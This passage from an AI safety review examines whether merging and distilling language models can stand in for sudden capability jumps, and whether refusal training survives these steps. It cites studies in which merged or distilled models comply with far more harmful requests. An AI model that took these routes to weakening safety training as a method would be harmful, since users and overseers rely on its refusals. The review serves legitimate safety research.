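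Liang and colleagues compared all these methods except stacking on the same models. They used a model with 35 billion parameters and six specialists derived from it, including ones for general reasoning, following instructions and business tasks that require tools. Every method had the same budget and the same pool of training problems. They measured how much of the specialists' average gain each combined model recovered.

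| Method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Averaging all the weights | 24.1% |
| Adding task vectors | 37.1% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Finetuning on specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Off-policy distillation | 24.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97.0% |

Plain on-policy distillation did worse than TIES, so letting the recipient write its own text isn't enough. On the business tasks with tools, it scored 69.3, below the 72.9 of the model it started from. The full method first merges the specialists and the original model by averaging their weights, then distils the specialists into the merged model. It also focuses on problems that a specialist solves and the original model doesn't. Averaging raised the overlap between the recipient's 32 most probable next tokens and each specialist's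 by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, which made the specialists' feedback more useful.

The differences are smaller than these percentages suggest. The specialists scored 73.67 on average and the original model 70.10, so the gain was under four points, and TIES beat plain on-policy distillation by less than half a point. Four of the six skills had only internal tests, which outsiders can't check. But the study still gives good reason to doubt that an arbitrary method will transfer a skill at all, even before anyone measures safety.

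It also shows that the way the loss is averaged in distillation works much like λ. With several donors, a common method is to average the loss over all tokens. The general-reasoning answers in this study ran to about 5,500 tokens and the perception answers to about 1,100, so a plain average gives each reasoning answer about five times the weight of a perception answer. Liang and colleagues instead gave each donor equal weight. None of their specialists taught safety, but refusals tend to be short, so in a plain average they could easily count for less than long coding solutions. An experimenter who reports that distillation weakened refusals should therefore say how the loss was averaged.

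### Distillation in released models

The Chinese company DeepSeek builds its largest models by distilling specialists. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, work as an agent and following instructions. An agent here is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Each specialist first learned from examples and then went through RL. DeepSeek then trained a single model on its own writing, with more than ten specialists as teachers and the loss

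L(θ) = Σ_i w_i KL(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_θ is the single model, π_i is specialist number *i*, and w_i is the importance DeepSeek gave it. This stage entirely replaced the one in which earlier DeepSeek models had done RL on a mixture of subjects. DeepSeek claims that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights or mixing subjects in RL. The larger of the two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, so this is not just a method for small research models.

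Upstage used twelve specialists for Solar Open 2. Some taught reasoning or tool use, while others taught safety, human preferences and abstention (declining to answer instead of guessing). Each prompt went to one specialist, and the final model trained only on the reverse-KL loss. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, describes a similar process with six specialists trained by RL and a seventh, for software engineering, trained on examples. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining experts in coding, tool use, terminal work, web design in code and general knowledge. The developers chose on-policy distillation partly to reduce a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. Zhang also lists public reports on Qwen, MiMo and GLM models that use on-policy distillation, in some cases to pass ability from a strong model to a weaker one.

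Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection, is the closest match to a composition experiment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained one expert for reasoning and long agentic tasks and, separately, an alignment expert for safety, helpfulness and conversation. It then made a new student model from a checkpoint saved before either expert's specialised training. The student first trained on the examples used for both experts and on text the experts had written. This off-policy stage didn't recover both experts' performance, so Reflection added on-policy distillation, in which the student made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks per training step.

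Reflection decided in advance which expert would teach which tasks. The agentic expert taught all the mathematics, science, coding and search tasks, and the alignment expert taught all the safety and conversation tasks. Each attempt at an instruction-following or long-document task had an even chance of going to either expert. On some tasks with tools, the agentic expert taught 60 per cent of attempts and the alignment expert taught the rest.

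The student scored close to its teachers on most tests. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it scored 96.9 and the agentic expert 97.3. It scored 40.2 on one coding test, below the expert's 43.4, and 67.1 on another, above the expert's 62.2. On a test of tool use in a simulated bank, it scored 35.1 and the alignment expert 26.0, perhaps because the agentic expert had taught it part of that skill. So a combined model can do better than one of its teachers.

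Reflection worried that the student would merely switch between its teachers, acting like one on chatty prompts and like the other on technical ones. It called this split-braining and tested for it by putting hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The student reasoned about as well as before. But models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A composition experiment could miss this kind of failure if it tests refusals only in ordinary chat. It should also include harmful requests in the middle of a coding task, where the donor's influence is likely to be strongest.

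Reflection also tracked safety during RL and distillation. During RL, the alignment expert's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, but its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. During distillation, refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4 per cent and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9 per cent. Reflection saw this reversal repeatedly as it developed the model. Distillation may have corrected an expert that had become too quick to refuse, so the fall in refusal of harmful requests isn't clear evidence of harm. But it happened even though the alignment expert taught every safety task.

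### Does this make the experiment realistic?

The case for composition experiments is strongest for on-policy distillation from an RL-trained specialist, because companies use that step to make the models they release. A merge of two small chatbots can be dismissed as artificial much more easily. Beam's student learned advanced coding from an expert and got no reward of its own for solving the tasks. If safety failed at that step, the failure would be in the product itself, so its importance would not depend on an analogy.

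Reflection's process strengthens the argument because it gave dedicated safety training to one expert and most of the training for long technical tasks to the other. The agentic expert therefore had no such safety training to lose as its ability grew. The final model was the first to combine that safety training with the agentic ability, so it is the natural place to check whether they are compatible.

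Still, in the usual composition experiment, the recipient finishes its safety training before it learns something else from a donor, often with nothing to reinforce its refusals. Beam's student instead learned safety and technical skill together, with a separate teacher for each. An experimenter could come closer to this by using a frozen copy of the recipient as a second teacher on harmful requests. Liang and colleagues preserve general skills in a similar way, using a frozen copy of their student's starting point as its teacher on about a sixth of the new problems. An experiment without a safety teacher probably weakens safety more than production does. And since DeepSeek chose distillation partly to avoid the drawbacks of merging, its example does little to show that Ma and colleagues' merges are realistic.

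A more serious reply is that the feared jump would already have happened before distillation. The specialists gained their new abilities in RL, and distillation only moved those abilities into another model. Upstage says it wanted the final model to match its twelve specialists rather than surpass them, so it left out any reward for solving the tasks. Reflection's RL campaign ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors, and performance was still improving as the company added computing power. If a system's reasoning suddenly became much more general, it would probably happen during a campaign like that.

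How much this reply matters depends on what would make the jump dangerous. On Soares's account, how the system came to reason well shouldn't matter much, so a recipient that really acquired the donor's reasoning should be at risk too. On Byrnes's account, the danger lies in open-ended learning. A recipient that only imitates the results skips that learning, so it could remain safe even if a model that went through it did not.

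Distillation also makes one kind of failure hard to interpret. If a recipient stops refusing after imitating a donor that never refused, it may have copied the donor rather than reasoned its way out of refusing. An RL-trained expert has no donor to copy. Reflection could test the reply fairly directly by giving the agentic expert the safety training before RL, then checking its refusals at intervals as its scores rose.

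## Is the added capability general, new and sudden?

A successful merge or distillation raises the recipient's test scores, but the recipient may be solving problems it could never solve before, or it may just be solving more often the problems it used to solve occasionally. Soares's argument is about systems that can do things in many subjects that their earlier versions couldn't do at all. An experiment that only makes a chatbot more consistent at school algebra reproduces very little of that, even if the score rises a lot.

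### Reach and reliability

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can fail a problem nine times and solve it on the tenth. Researchers use this to tell the two changes apart. They let the model try each problem *k* times and count it as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in this way. If a model has probability *p* of solving a particular problem in one attempt, then for that problem

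pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail with one attempt (*k* = 1), but it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k for a large *k* shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

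A model's success rate with one attempt can rise while its success rate with many attempts falls. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compare two hypothetical models on three problems. The first solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and the second solves each with probability 0.5. With one attempt per problem, the first model has the higher average success rate, 0.60 against 0.50. With 256 attempts, its average is lower, 0.85 against practically 1, because it still often fails the third problem.

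RL seems to have roughly this effect. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems with checkable answers. The RL versions did better at *k* = 1, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

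A distilled model, by contrast, scored clearly higher than its base model across the whole range of *k*. DeepSeek had trained this 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to imitate its much larger R1 model. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely, whereas distillation can add new ones, although they tested only one distilled model.

The arithmetic of RL helps explain the difference. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward *r* of 1 or 0 for each attempt. Training then makes attempt *i* more or less likely in proportion to

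A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every A_i is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about the problem. With *p* = 0.01 and eight attempts, this happens 92 per cent of the time. Easier problems then determine how the model changes, and it may lose its rare successes on the hard ones. Kim and colleagues looked at 18 problems that a small model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. After RL, it no longer solved three of them at all. A donor can supply solutions that the recipient would never have found, so distillation avoids this trap.

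### New knowledge or better reasoning?

The donor might be passing on better reasoning or just more mathematical knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 7,500 training problems, removed those the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest. This should show the recipient how the donor reasons without teaching it anything it couldn't already work out. The trained model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 60 to 68 per cent, but the original model caught up as *k* increased.

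DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, which had trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers, kept its lead over the base model. It solved 70.0 per cent of the problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7 per cent for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts didn't improve its score. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends a model's capability only when it brings new knowledge.

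If they are right, distillation is a worse analogue of Soares's jump than the pass@k curves suggest, because he worries about better thinking in general, not more mathematical knowledge. But their comparison doesn't isolate knowledge well. DeepSeek's model had a different donor and at least 25 times as many training examples, and its lead on the AIME was only four problems out of 30.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a large gain from far less text. They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems, including the wrong solutions. Its pass@8 on the 2024 AIME rose from 46.9 to 82.7 per cent, while the best of three RL-trained versions of the same base reached 71.3 per cent. The model probably learned little mathematics from 920 solutions, since it had already been trained on an enormous amount of it. It seems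 to have learned a way of working, because its solutions contain expressions of doubt and changes of approach much like those in R1's.

The two results are compatible, because eight attempts are too few to show what the base model could solve with more. Good reasoning habits may greatly improve what a model usually solves without changing what it could solve in hundreds of attempts.

### Can RL extend a model's reach?

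Several researchers have since tested whether RL has to be so limited. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the problems that a model fails on every attempt. In each of three rounds, they found the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continued with RL. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the original models had left 538 test problems unsolved. The new method made 226 of these solvable, but 38 problems that the original models could solve became unsolvable.

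This does extend what the models can solve, but a teacher supplied the missing ideas, so it is better evidence for a little distillation followed by RL than for RL on the model's own attempts. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to finish within a length limit. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had distilled from a version of R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at its first attempt before the new training began. That is suspiciously low for a model built to reason at length, and it could have happened if a length limit was cutting off the model's answers.

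Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that finishing in time matters a great deal. Yang compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, which could all already reason at length, and divided each change in pass@1 into finishing (answering before the length limit), reliability (being right once finished) and reach. A problem counts towards reach if the RL model solved it but the starting model completed eight attempts and got them all wrong. Yang subtracts the reverse cases.

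Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. Under tight length limits, finishing the answer accounted for 82 per cent of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap on their own when the limits were looser. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and only about five of those successes held up.

The best evidence that RL can do more comes from tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for documents. To give the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find the director's name, then search for the nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 and the RL version solved 81. A version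 trained to imitate correct searches for the same training questions solved 73.

Here RL increased the number of questions the model could solve and imitation reduced it, the opposite of the result in mathematics. The evidence for a difference between RL and the original model is weak, because RL gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger, because nine questions were solvable only after RL and one only after imitation. However, Zhai and colleagues built the imitation examples from the dataset's annotations, not from a stronger model's reasoning, so this is a poor test of distillation.

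On mathematics problems, distillation from a strong donor can give a model solutions it lacked, while RL mostly makes its existing solutions more reliable. Measured by pass@k, distilled models have sometimes gained more new solutions than models trained with RL on their own attempts. This weakens the objection that composition experiments are a poor analogue because distillation only copies solutions, whereas RL lets a model find its own. However, the evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters and may not hold for the much larger RL runs at companies. Yue and colleagues suggest that more RL, and more interaction with an environment, could change the result.

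A gain in reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish nine times in ten. The model could already do each step, but its owners would certainly say it could now do something new. An experimenter therefore shouldn't dismiss a gain in reliability as irrelevant to a capability jump, especially if the recipient will work as an agent.

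None of these tests used merging. Since a merged model's added ability comes from the donor's earlier training, it probably has the limits of that training. A donor that learned mathematics by RL may mainly make the merged model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while one that learned by distillation may also help it solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

### How far does the gain spread?

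Some gains carry over to subjects outside the training. Hu and colleagues distilled a model using only competition mathematics, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, rose from 34.9 to 60.0. One of the RL-trained versions reached 57.7, so RL can produce such a gain too. The 20 RL models in Yang's study were trained almost entirely on mathematics. The 16 that started from models that rarely ran out of room all became more reliable at physics, by about three points on average.

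But these subjects are closely related, and all reward long, careful reasoning. Zhai and colleagues tested less closely related skills, and their model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after it learned to search.

The results are worse for on-policy distillation. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with a tiny model that had learned arithmetic puzzles of up to 10 operations. They trained a donor model by RL on puzzles with 11 to 14 operations and distilled it into a copy of the original. The copy recovered 93 to 96 per cent of the donor's gain on puzzles of that length, but only 76 to 86 per cent on puzzles with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on.

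The researchers then used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and donors that had each been trained on one set of mathematics problems. The recipients reached 97 per cent of their donors' scores on the easier tests, but on harder competitions they scored 8.6 points below the model they had started from. The donors had dropped 11.4 points. This result is partly circular. Wang and colleagues counted a test as outside the training range if any donor had scored 97 per cent or less of the original model's score on it, so it isn't surprising that the donors, and the recipients trained to imitate them, did badly on those tests.

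A further experiment avoids much of this problem by using a separate 32-billion-parameter donor that was generally better than the recipient, including on the hard competitions. After distillation on one narrow set of problems at a time, the recipient nearly matched the donor on the easier tests but finished 3 points below its own starting level on the harder ones. The narrow training therefore didn't pass on the donor's more general ability.

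When one-tenth of the training problems came from a wider collection, the recipient improved on all five mathematics tests and equalled the donor's pass@8 on two recent AIMEs. A composition experiment can therefore add ability well beyond school mathematics if it has both a strong general donor and varied training problems, but the usual experiment has a specialist donor and a narrow task.

A recipient that gains several skills may not be able to use them together. Wang and colleagues distilled coding ability and the ability to work with long documents into the same model. The model improved on separate tests of each skill, but its score on a test of understanding long pieces of code stayed at 44, while its two donors scored 50 and 58. Combining coding with tool use worked a little better, raising the score on a test of fixing real software from 6.6 to 8.1, though the donor scored 9.8.

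This matters for the mechanism Krakovna and colleagues proposed, in which gaining one missing skill suddenly makes a system's other skills far more effective. If that had happened here, the combined task should have improved more than the separate ones. The evidence is only a handful of tests on one small model, and neither skill is much like situational awareness, but so far the added skills look more like separate abilities than a general improvement in thinking.

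Adding more donors creates trade-offs between skills. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists with a common ancestor into one 4-billion-parameter model. Their results for three ways of preparing the recipient show that it gained the skills unevenly.

| Skill | Before | Donor | Distillation alone | Short training on donors' text first | Repeated small merges |
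|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 69.5 | 80.7 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Law | 61.8 | 73.4 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| Finance | 59.1 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 24.9 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
| Using tools | 5.3 | 66.7 | 7.9 | 31.6 | 69.3 |

Distillation alone transferred nearly all the skill in finance but almost none of the skill in tool use. A short period of training on the donors' text improved tool use but lowered scores in finance and instruction following by about three points each. This trade-off closely resembles the see-saw effect that led KAT-Coder's developers to choose distillation. It also occurs in merging. When Kim, Jang and colleagues merged just two donors before distillation, different mixing weights favoured different skills. An experimenter who reports only an average could easily call such a gain general when most of it came from one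 or two subjects.

### The donor ceiling

Distillation rewards a recipient only for matching its donor. In the 4-billion-parameter model above, even repeated merging left four of the five skills below the donor's level. When Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained a base model on answers from its own RL-trained version, the base model's score on a mathematics test rose from 62.6 to 74.2 per cent, still just short of the donor's 74.8.

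A donor ceiling limits what a composition experiment can reveal about unprecedented systems, because the donor already exists and researchers can already study its behavior. If a system becomes dangerous only when its reasoning passes a level no model has reached, no existing donor can carry a recipient past that level. The experiment produces a new combination of abilities and safety training, but it probably doesn't produce a new kind of reasoning.

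A recipient can outperform its donor. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of donors with similar scores, one trained by RL and the other on worked examples, and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same 9-billion-parameter model. On geometry problems, the starting model scored 79.7 and the RL donor 84.2, but the recipient scored 91.5. On a test of operating phone apps, the recipient also outscored its RL donor, by 24.2 to 23.4.

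These recipients probably discovered little that was beyond their donors. The lead on phone apps is three extra successes in 351 attempts. Huang and colleagues also picked each recipient's best checkpoint by its score on the test, while they picked donors to match each other rather than to be as good as possible. Still, the seven-point lead in geometry is too large to ignore, and Wang and colleagues' recipient also beat its donor on one competition, by 100 to 95. A recipient can therefore outscore its donor on a particular test, but existing models already do well or moderately well on all these kinds of test.

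In the same study, the two phone-app donors scored less than a point apart, but the recipient of the donor trained on examples gained only 2.3 points, while the recipient of the RL donor gained 6.6. Experimenters therefore can't rely on the donor's score to judge how large a jump the recipient has made. Huang and colleagues suspect that recipients gain more from RL donors because RL moves a donor less far from the starting point it shares with the recipient.

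How much the ceiling matters depends on whether the danger comes from a particular level of ability or from the gap between a system's ability and its safety training. Soares mostly seems to mean a level, since he compares humans with chimps. But if safety training fails because it was fitted to a much weaker model, researchers can test that well below the frontier by giving an older safety-trained model the abilities of a recent one. The jump would be large for the recipient, even though researchers would learn nothing new about the donor. The rise from 5 to 69 in tool use shows that such a large jump is possible for at least one skill.

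### Sudden gains

A sudden jump in capability would give people less time to notice that something had gone wrong. During ordinary training, developers can save copies of the model, test each one, and add more safety training if it starts to comply with harmful requests. Distillation allows the same checks because it takes many training steps. Merging is much more sudden because it changes all the weights in one operation. The experimenter can make weaker mixtures by lowering λ, but these are separate merges, not stages the model passed through as it learned.

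Since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, researchers have disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly without an experimenter's help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models perform no better than chance until they pass a certain size or amount of computing power, and then these abilities appear abruptly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. It also cites Ganguli and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear just as unexpectedly.

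In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score tests. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the test gives no credit unless all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its test score rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a graph of test scores, even though accuracy per token improved steadily.

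This reply explains some of the reported cases, but current evidence is against treating every sharp gain as an illusion. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have since also found abrupt changes in smooth measures, in the losses on individual examples, and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities even in very small models, so researchers may be able to study sudden gains in training directly with little compute, without using a merge as a substitute.

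Schaeffer's point is also only partly reassuring, because many real-world tasks give no partial credit. An attack on a computer network usually achieves nothing if one essential step fails, so steady improvement at each step could still produce a sudden change in what an attacker can do. Anyone tracking the smooth measure would have warning of that change, but a merge gives no such warning because there is no gradual improvement to track.

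Most of the original evidence for emergence also compared separate models of different sizes. A sudden difference between models differs from an ability that appears suddenly during a single training run. A company may release a larger model months after the previous one, and its users get the new ability all at once. In this respect, a merge is more like the step from one release to the next than like anything that happens during training.

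Experimenters can also control how sudden a merge is. Kim, Jang and colleagues alternated merging with distillation. After every 25 training updates, they checked each skill and added 0.3 of its donor's task vector if the model had recovered no more than 60 per cent of that donor's gain. On average, this recovered 86.9 per cent of the donors' gains. Adding the same total amount of each task vector before distillation recovered 79.0 per cent, and adding it all afterwards recovered only 23.3 per cent. They didn't test refusals, but a safety researcher could use the same design to find out whether a recipient keeps more of its safety training when it gains the capability in small steps.

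## Does safety training survive the addition?

Safety training sometimes survives almost intact, but in other cases the model complies with more than three times as many harmful requests as before. The outcome often depends on details that have little to do with how capable the model has become, such as whether the experimenter adds or averages two sets of weight changes, or how the training text is formatted.

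### An early warning

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, which much of the later work on merging and safety cites. They found that these methods passed on misalignment as well as expertise. To prevent this, they generated artificial examples of safe behaviour and of the specialist subject, and used both sets to combine the models in a way that maximised safety alongside expertise. The resulting models did well on both.

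*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites the work of Hammoud and colleagues as showing that a merge can be unsafe even if every model in it was safe. Hammoud and colleagues' own summary makes a weaker claim, that misalignment spreads from one model to another. The difference matters for the analogy with a sharp capability jump. A model can pick up unsafe behavior from a donor through either merging or distillation, but a loss of safety among models that were all safe would be harder to attribute to the donor.

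### Adding a specialist to a safe model

An unsafe donor doesn't always make the merged model unsafe. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduces MergeAlign, which is the plain sum of task vectors with the donor at full strength (λ = 1). The researchers wanted to make specialist models safer, but because the sum is the same in either order, their experiment also tests adding a specialist's knowledge to a safe model.

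The recipient was Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the donors were a medical and a financial model built on the same base. The researchers tested safety with 659 red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke bad behaviour, and 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails collection. Automatic judges classed each answer as safe or unsafe. On the red-team prompts, the recipient gave safe answers 98.8 per cent of the time, the medical donor 29.7 per cent and the financial donor 53.0 per cent. The merged models scored 98.3 and 97.9 per cent. On BeaverTails, both merged models did slightly better than the recipient.

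The donors probably did so little damage because they had never learned to refuse. Their base model gave safe answers to only 22.6 per cent of the red-team prompts, so specialist training hadn't made them less safe. In the two-weight model from earlier, they resemble a donor of (0, 2), whose safety weight is zero rather than negative. A donor whose training had removed its refusals would be more like (−1.5, 2).

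The researchers also tried Slerp, a method that blends the two models' weights instead of adding both sets of changes in full. These merged models gave safe answers to about 92 per cent of the red-team prompts, although they gained about as much specialist ability. A blend keeps only part of what safety training changed, so some loss of safety should be expected even when the donor is harmless.

The gain in ability was real but small, and in medicine it was too small to count as a jump. The recipient's average on five medical tests rose from 58.1 to 61.3, almost exactly the donor's level, and its average on five financial tests rose from 70.8 to 74.1. Over half of the medical gain came from a single test. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the merged model scored 37.6, down from the recipient's 39.4 before the merge.

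The team then tried donors with broader skills, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. A merge with a coding model was safer than the coding model alone and coded nearly as well. A merge with a mathematics model lost both safety and mathematical skill. The researchers suggest that mathematics depends on core reasoning abilities that are very sensitive to changes in the weights. Of the four donors, the mathematics model is probably the closest to what Soares has in mind, but its merge can't show that better reasoning undermines safety, because the merged model didn't reason better.

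### Ordinary and protected merges

Roy and colleagues achieved a larger gain. They merged a safety-trained version of Llama-3 8B with an ordinary instruction-following version and one or more specialists, and compared standard merging methods with their own, AlignMerge. Their method looks for a change δ to the instruction-following model's weights that makes the following sum as small as possible:

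Σ_k w_k‖δ − Δ_k‖² + *a*‖*P*δ‖² + *b* max(0, *A*_min − *A*)²

Δ_k is the change that would turn the starting model into model *k*, and w_k is that model's importance, so the first term pulls the merge towards the models it combines. *P* picks out the directions in which small changes to the weights most affect how the model handles safety prompts, and the second term penalises movement in those directions. *A* is an alignment score, and the third term applies only if *A* falls below a minimum, *A*_min. The constants *a* and *b* set the strength of the two penalties.

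The two-weight model illustrates the second term. The recipient is at (1, 0), and the donor would move it by (−0.6, 2). Full addition gives (0.4, 2), which has the skill but no longer refuses. If the experimenter penalises changes to the first weight, with *a* = 4, the best change to that weight shrinks from −0.6 to −0.6/(1 + 4) = −0.12. The second weight still changes by 2, so the merged model is at (0.88, 2), which has the skill and still refuses.

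Roy and colleagues' results look similar. The safety-trained model gave toxic answers 6.1 per cent of the time and scored 69.2 on reasoning. Simple averaging raised the reasoning score to 78.4 but also raised toxicity to 22.7 per cent, not far below the specialists' 24 to 26 per cent. AlignMerge scored 79.6 on reasoning with a toxicity rate of 8.3 per cent. Their version of Hammoud and colleagues' remedy scored 78.0 with a toxicity rate of 10.5 per cent. When they removed either of AlignMerge's two safety terms, toxicity rose to about 14 per cent and reasoning barely changed. Across four other model families, the toxicity rate was 23.4 per cent with averaging and 8.9 per cent with AlignMerge.

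Whether some methods appear to preserve safety depends on which model is the baseline. A TIES merge had a toxicity rate of 17.6 per cent, slightly below the ordinary instruction-following model's 18.4 per cent but nearly three times the safety-trained model's rate. The safety-trained model is the better baseline for a composition experiment because the merge puts its extra safety at risk.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can gain about ten points in reasoning and keep most of its safety. It also suggests that the reasoning gain didn't cause the damage to safety, because averaging and AlignMerge produced similar reasoning scores but very different toxicity rates. But AlignMerge requires safety prompts to find the directions it protects. Its success shows that the ability and the safety can coexist in one model, but it doesn't show that the safety would have lasted without protection.

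### Moving back towards the base model

Another kind of merge has no specialist donor. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended chat models with the base models they came from. They mainly wanted to fix the overconfidence that chat training tends to cause, but they also tested safety at nine points along the blend.

The safety tests were ToxiGen, a test of toxicity on which a higher score is safer, and WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 on ToxiGen as a chat model and 43.2 as a base model. A blend of nine-tenths chat model and one-tenth base model scored 58.2, losing about two-thirds of the chat model's gain over the base model. The same blend of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 58.1, down from 82.8 for the chat model and below the base model's 60.3.

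Other abilities from chat training hardly changed at that point. Gemma's instruction-following score fell from 77.1 to 76.2 and its score on hard mathematics problems from 55.8 to 55.1, so a team that tested only usefulness would have noticed almost no change.

The fall may partly reflect how the test works. Gemma's base model and the five blends nearest to it all scored 43.2 or 43.3, which is suspiciously constant for models with different weights. They may have been giving the same answer to every item, in which case the score is a poor measure of how toxic they would be in conversation.

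WMDP scores changed much less. Gemma went from 56.4 as a chat model to between 57.2 and 58.8 in the blends, and Qwen went from 58.4 to at most 62.5. This isn't evidence that safety training survived, because WMDP tests whether a model has dangerous knowledge, not whether it refuses to share it. The base models already had that knowledge, and the chat models kept it.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier also argue that no blend is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but their figures don't quite support this. All nine Qwen blends scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points, and most scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge. The differences are small, but a merged model's scores evidently don't have to fall between those of its parent models.

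The effect of a blend on safety also depends on which model is blended in. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) examines models that become less safe when they are fine-tuned for a particular task. Blending the fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduced this loss of safety and improved task performance, without any extra safety data. The earlier version was the safer one, so blending it back in restored some safety rather than removing it.

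### Distilling on harmless text

In distillation, safety can fall even when the donor is safety-trained and the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families: Llama (8 billion parameters to 3 billion), Gemma (9 billion to 2 billion) and Qwen (7 billion to 3 billion). They used Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The training gave equal weight to Dolly's answers and the donor's probabilities for each token.

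Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The researchers trained one set of recipients on text in this format and another on the same text without the markers. They then tested all the recipients in the normal chat format on four sets of harmful requests and counted how often the models complied.

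Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0 to 51.4 per cent with the chat template, but only to 19.2 per cent without it. On HarmBench, Llama's compliance rose from 12.2 to 39.8 per cent with the template and to 29.8 per cent without it. Qwen's rose from 17.7 to 30.8 per cent with the template and hardly changed without it. The loss of safety also depended on the test, since Llama's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by at most four percentage points.

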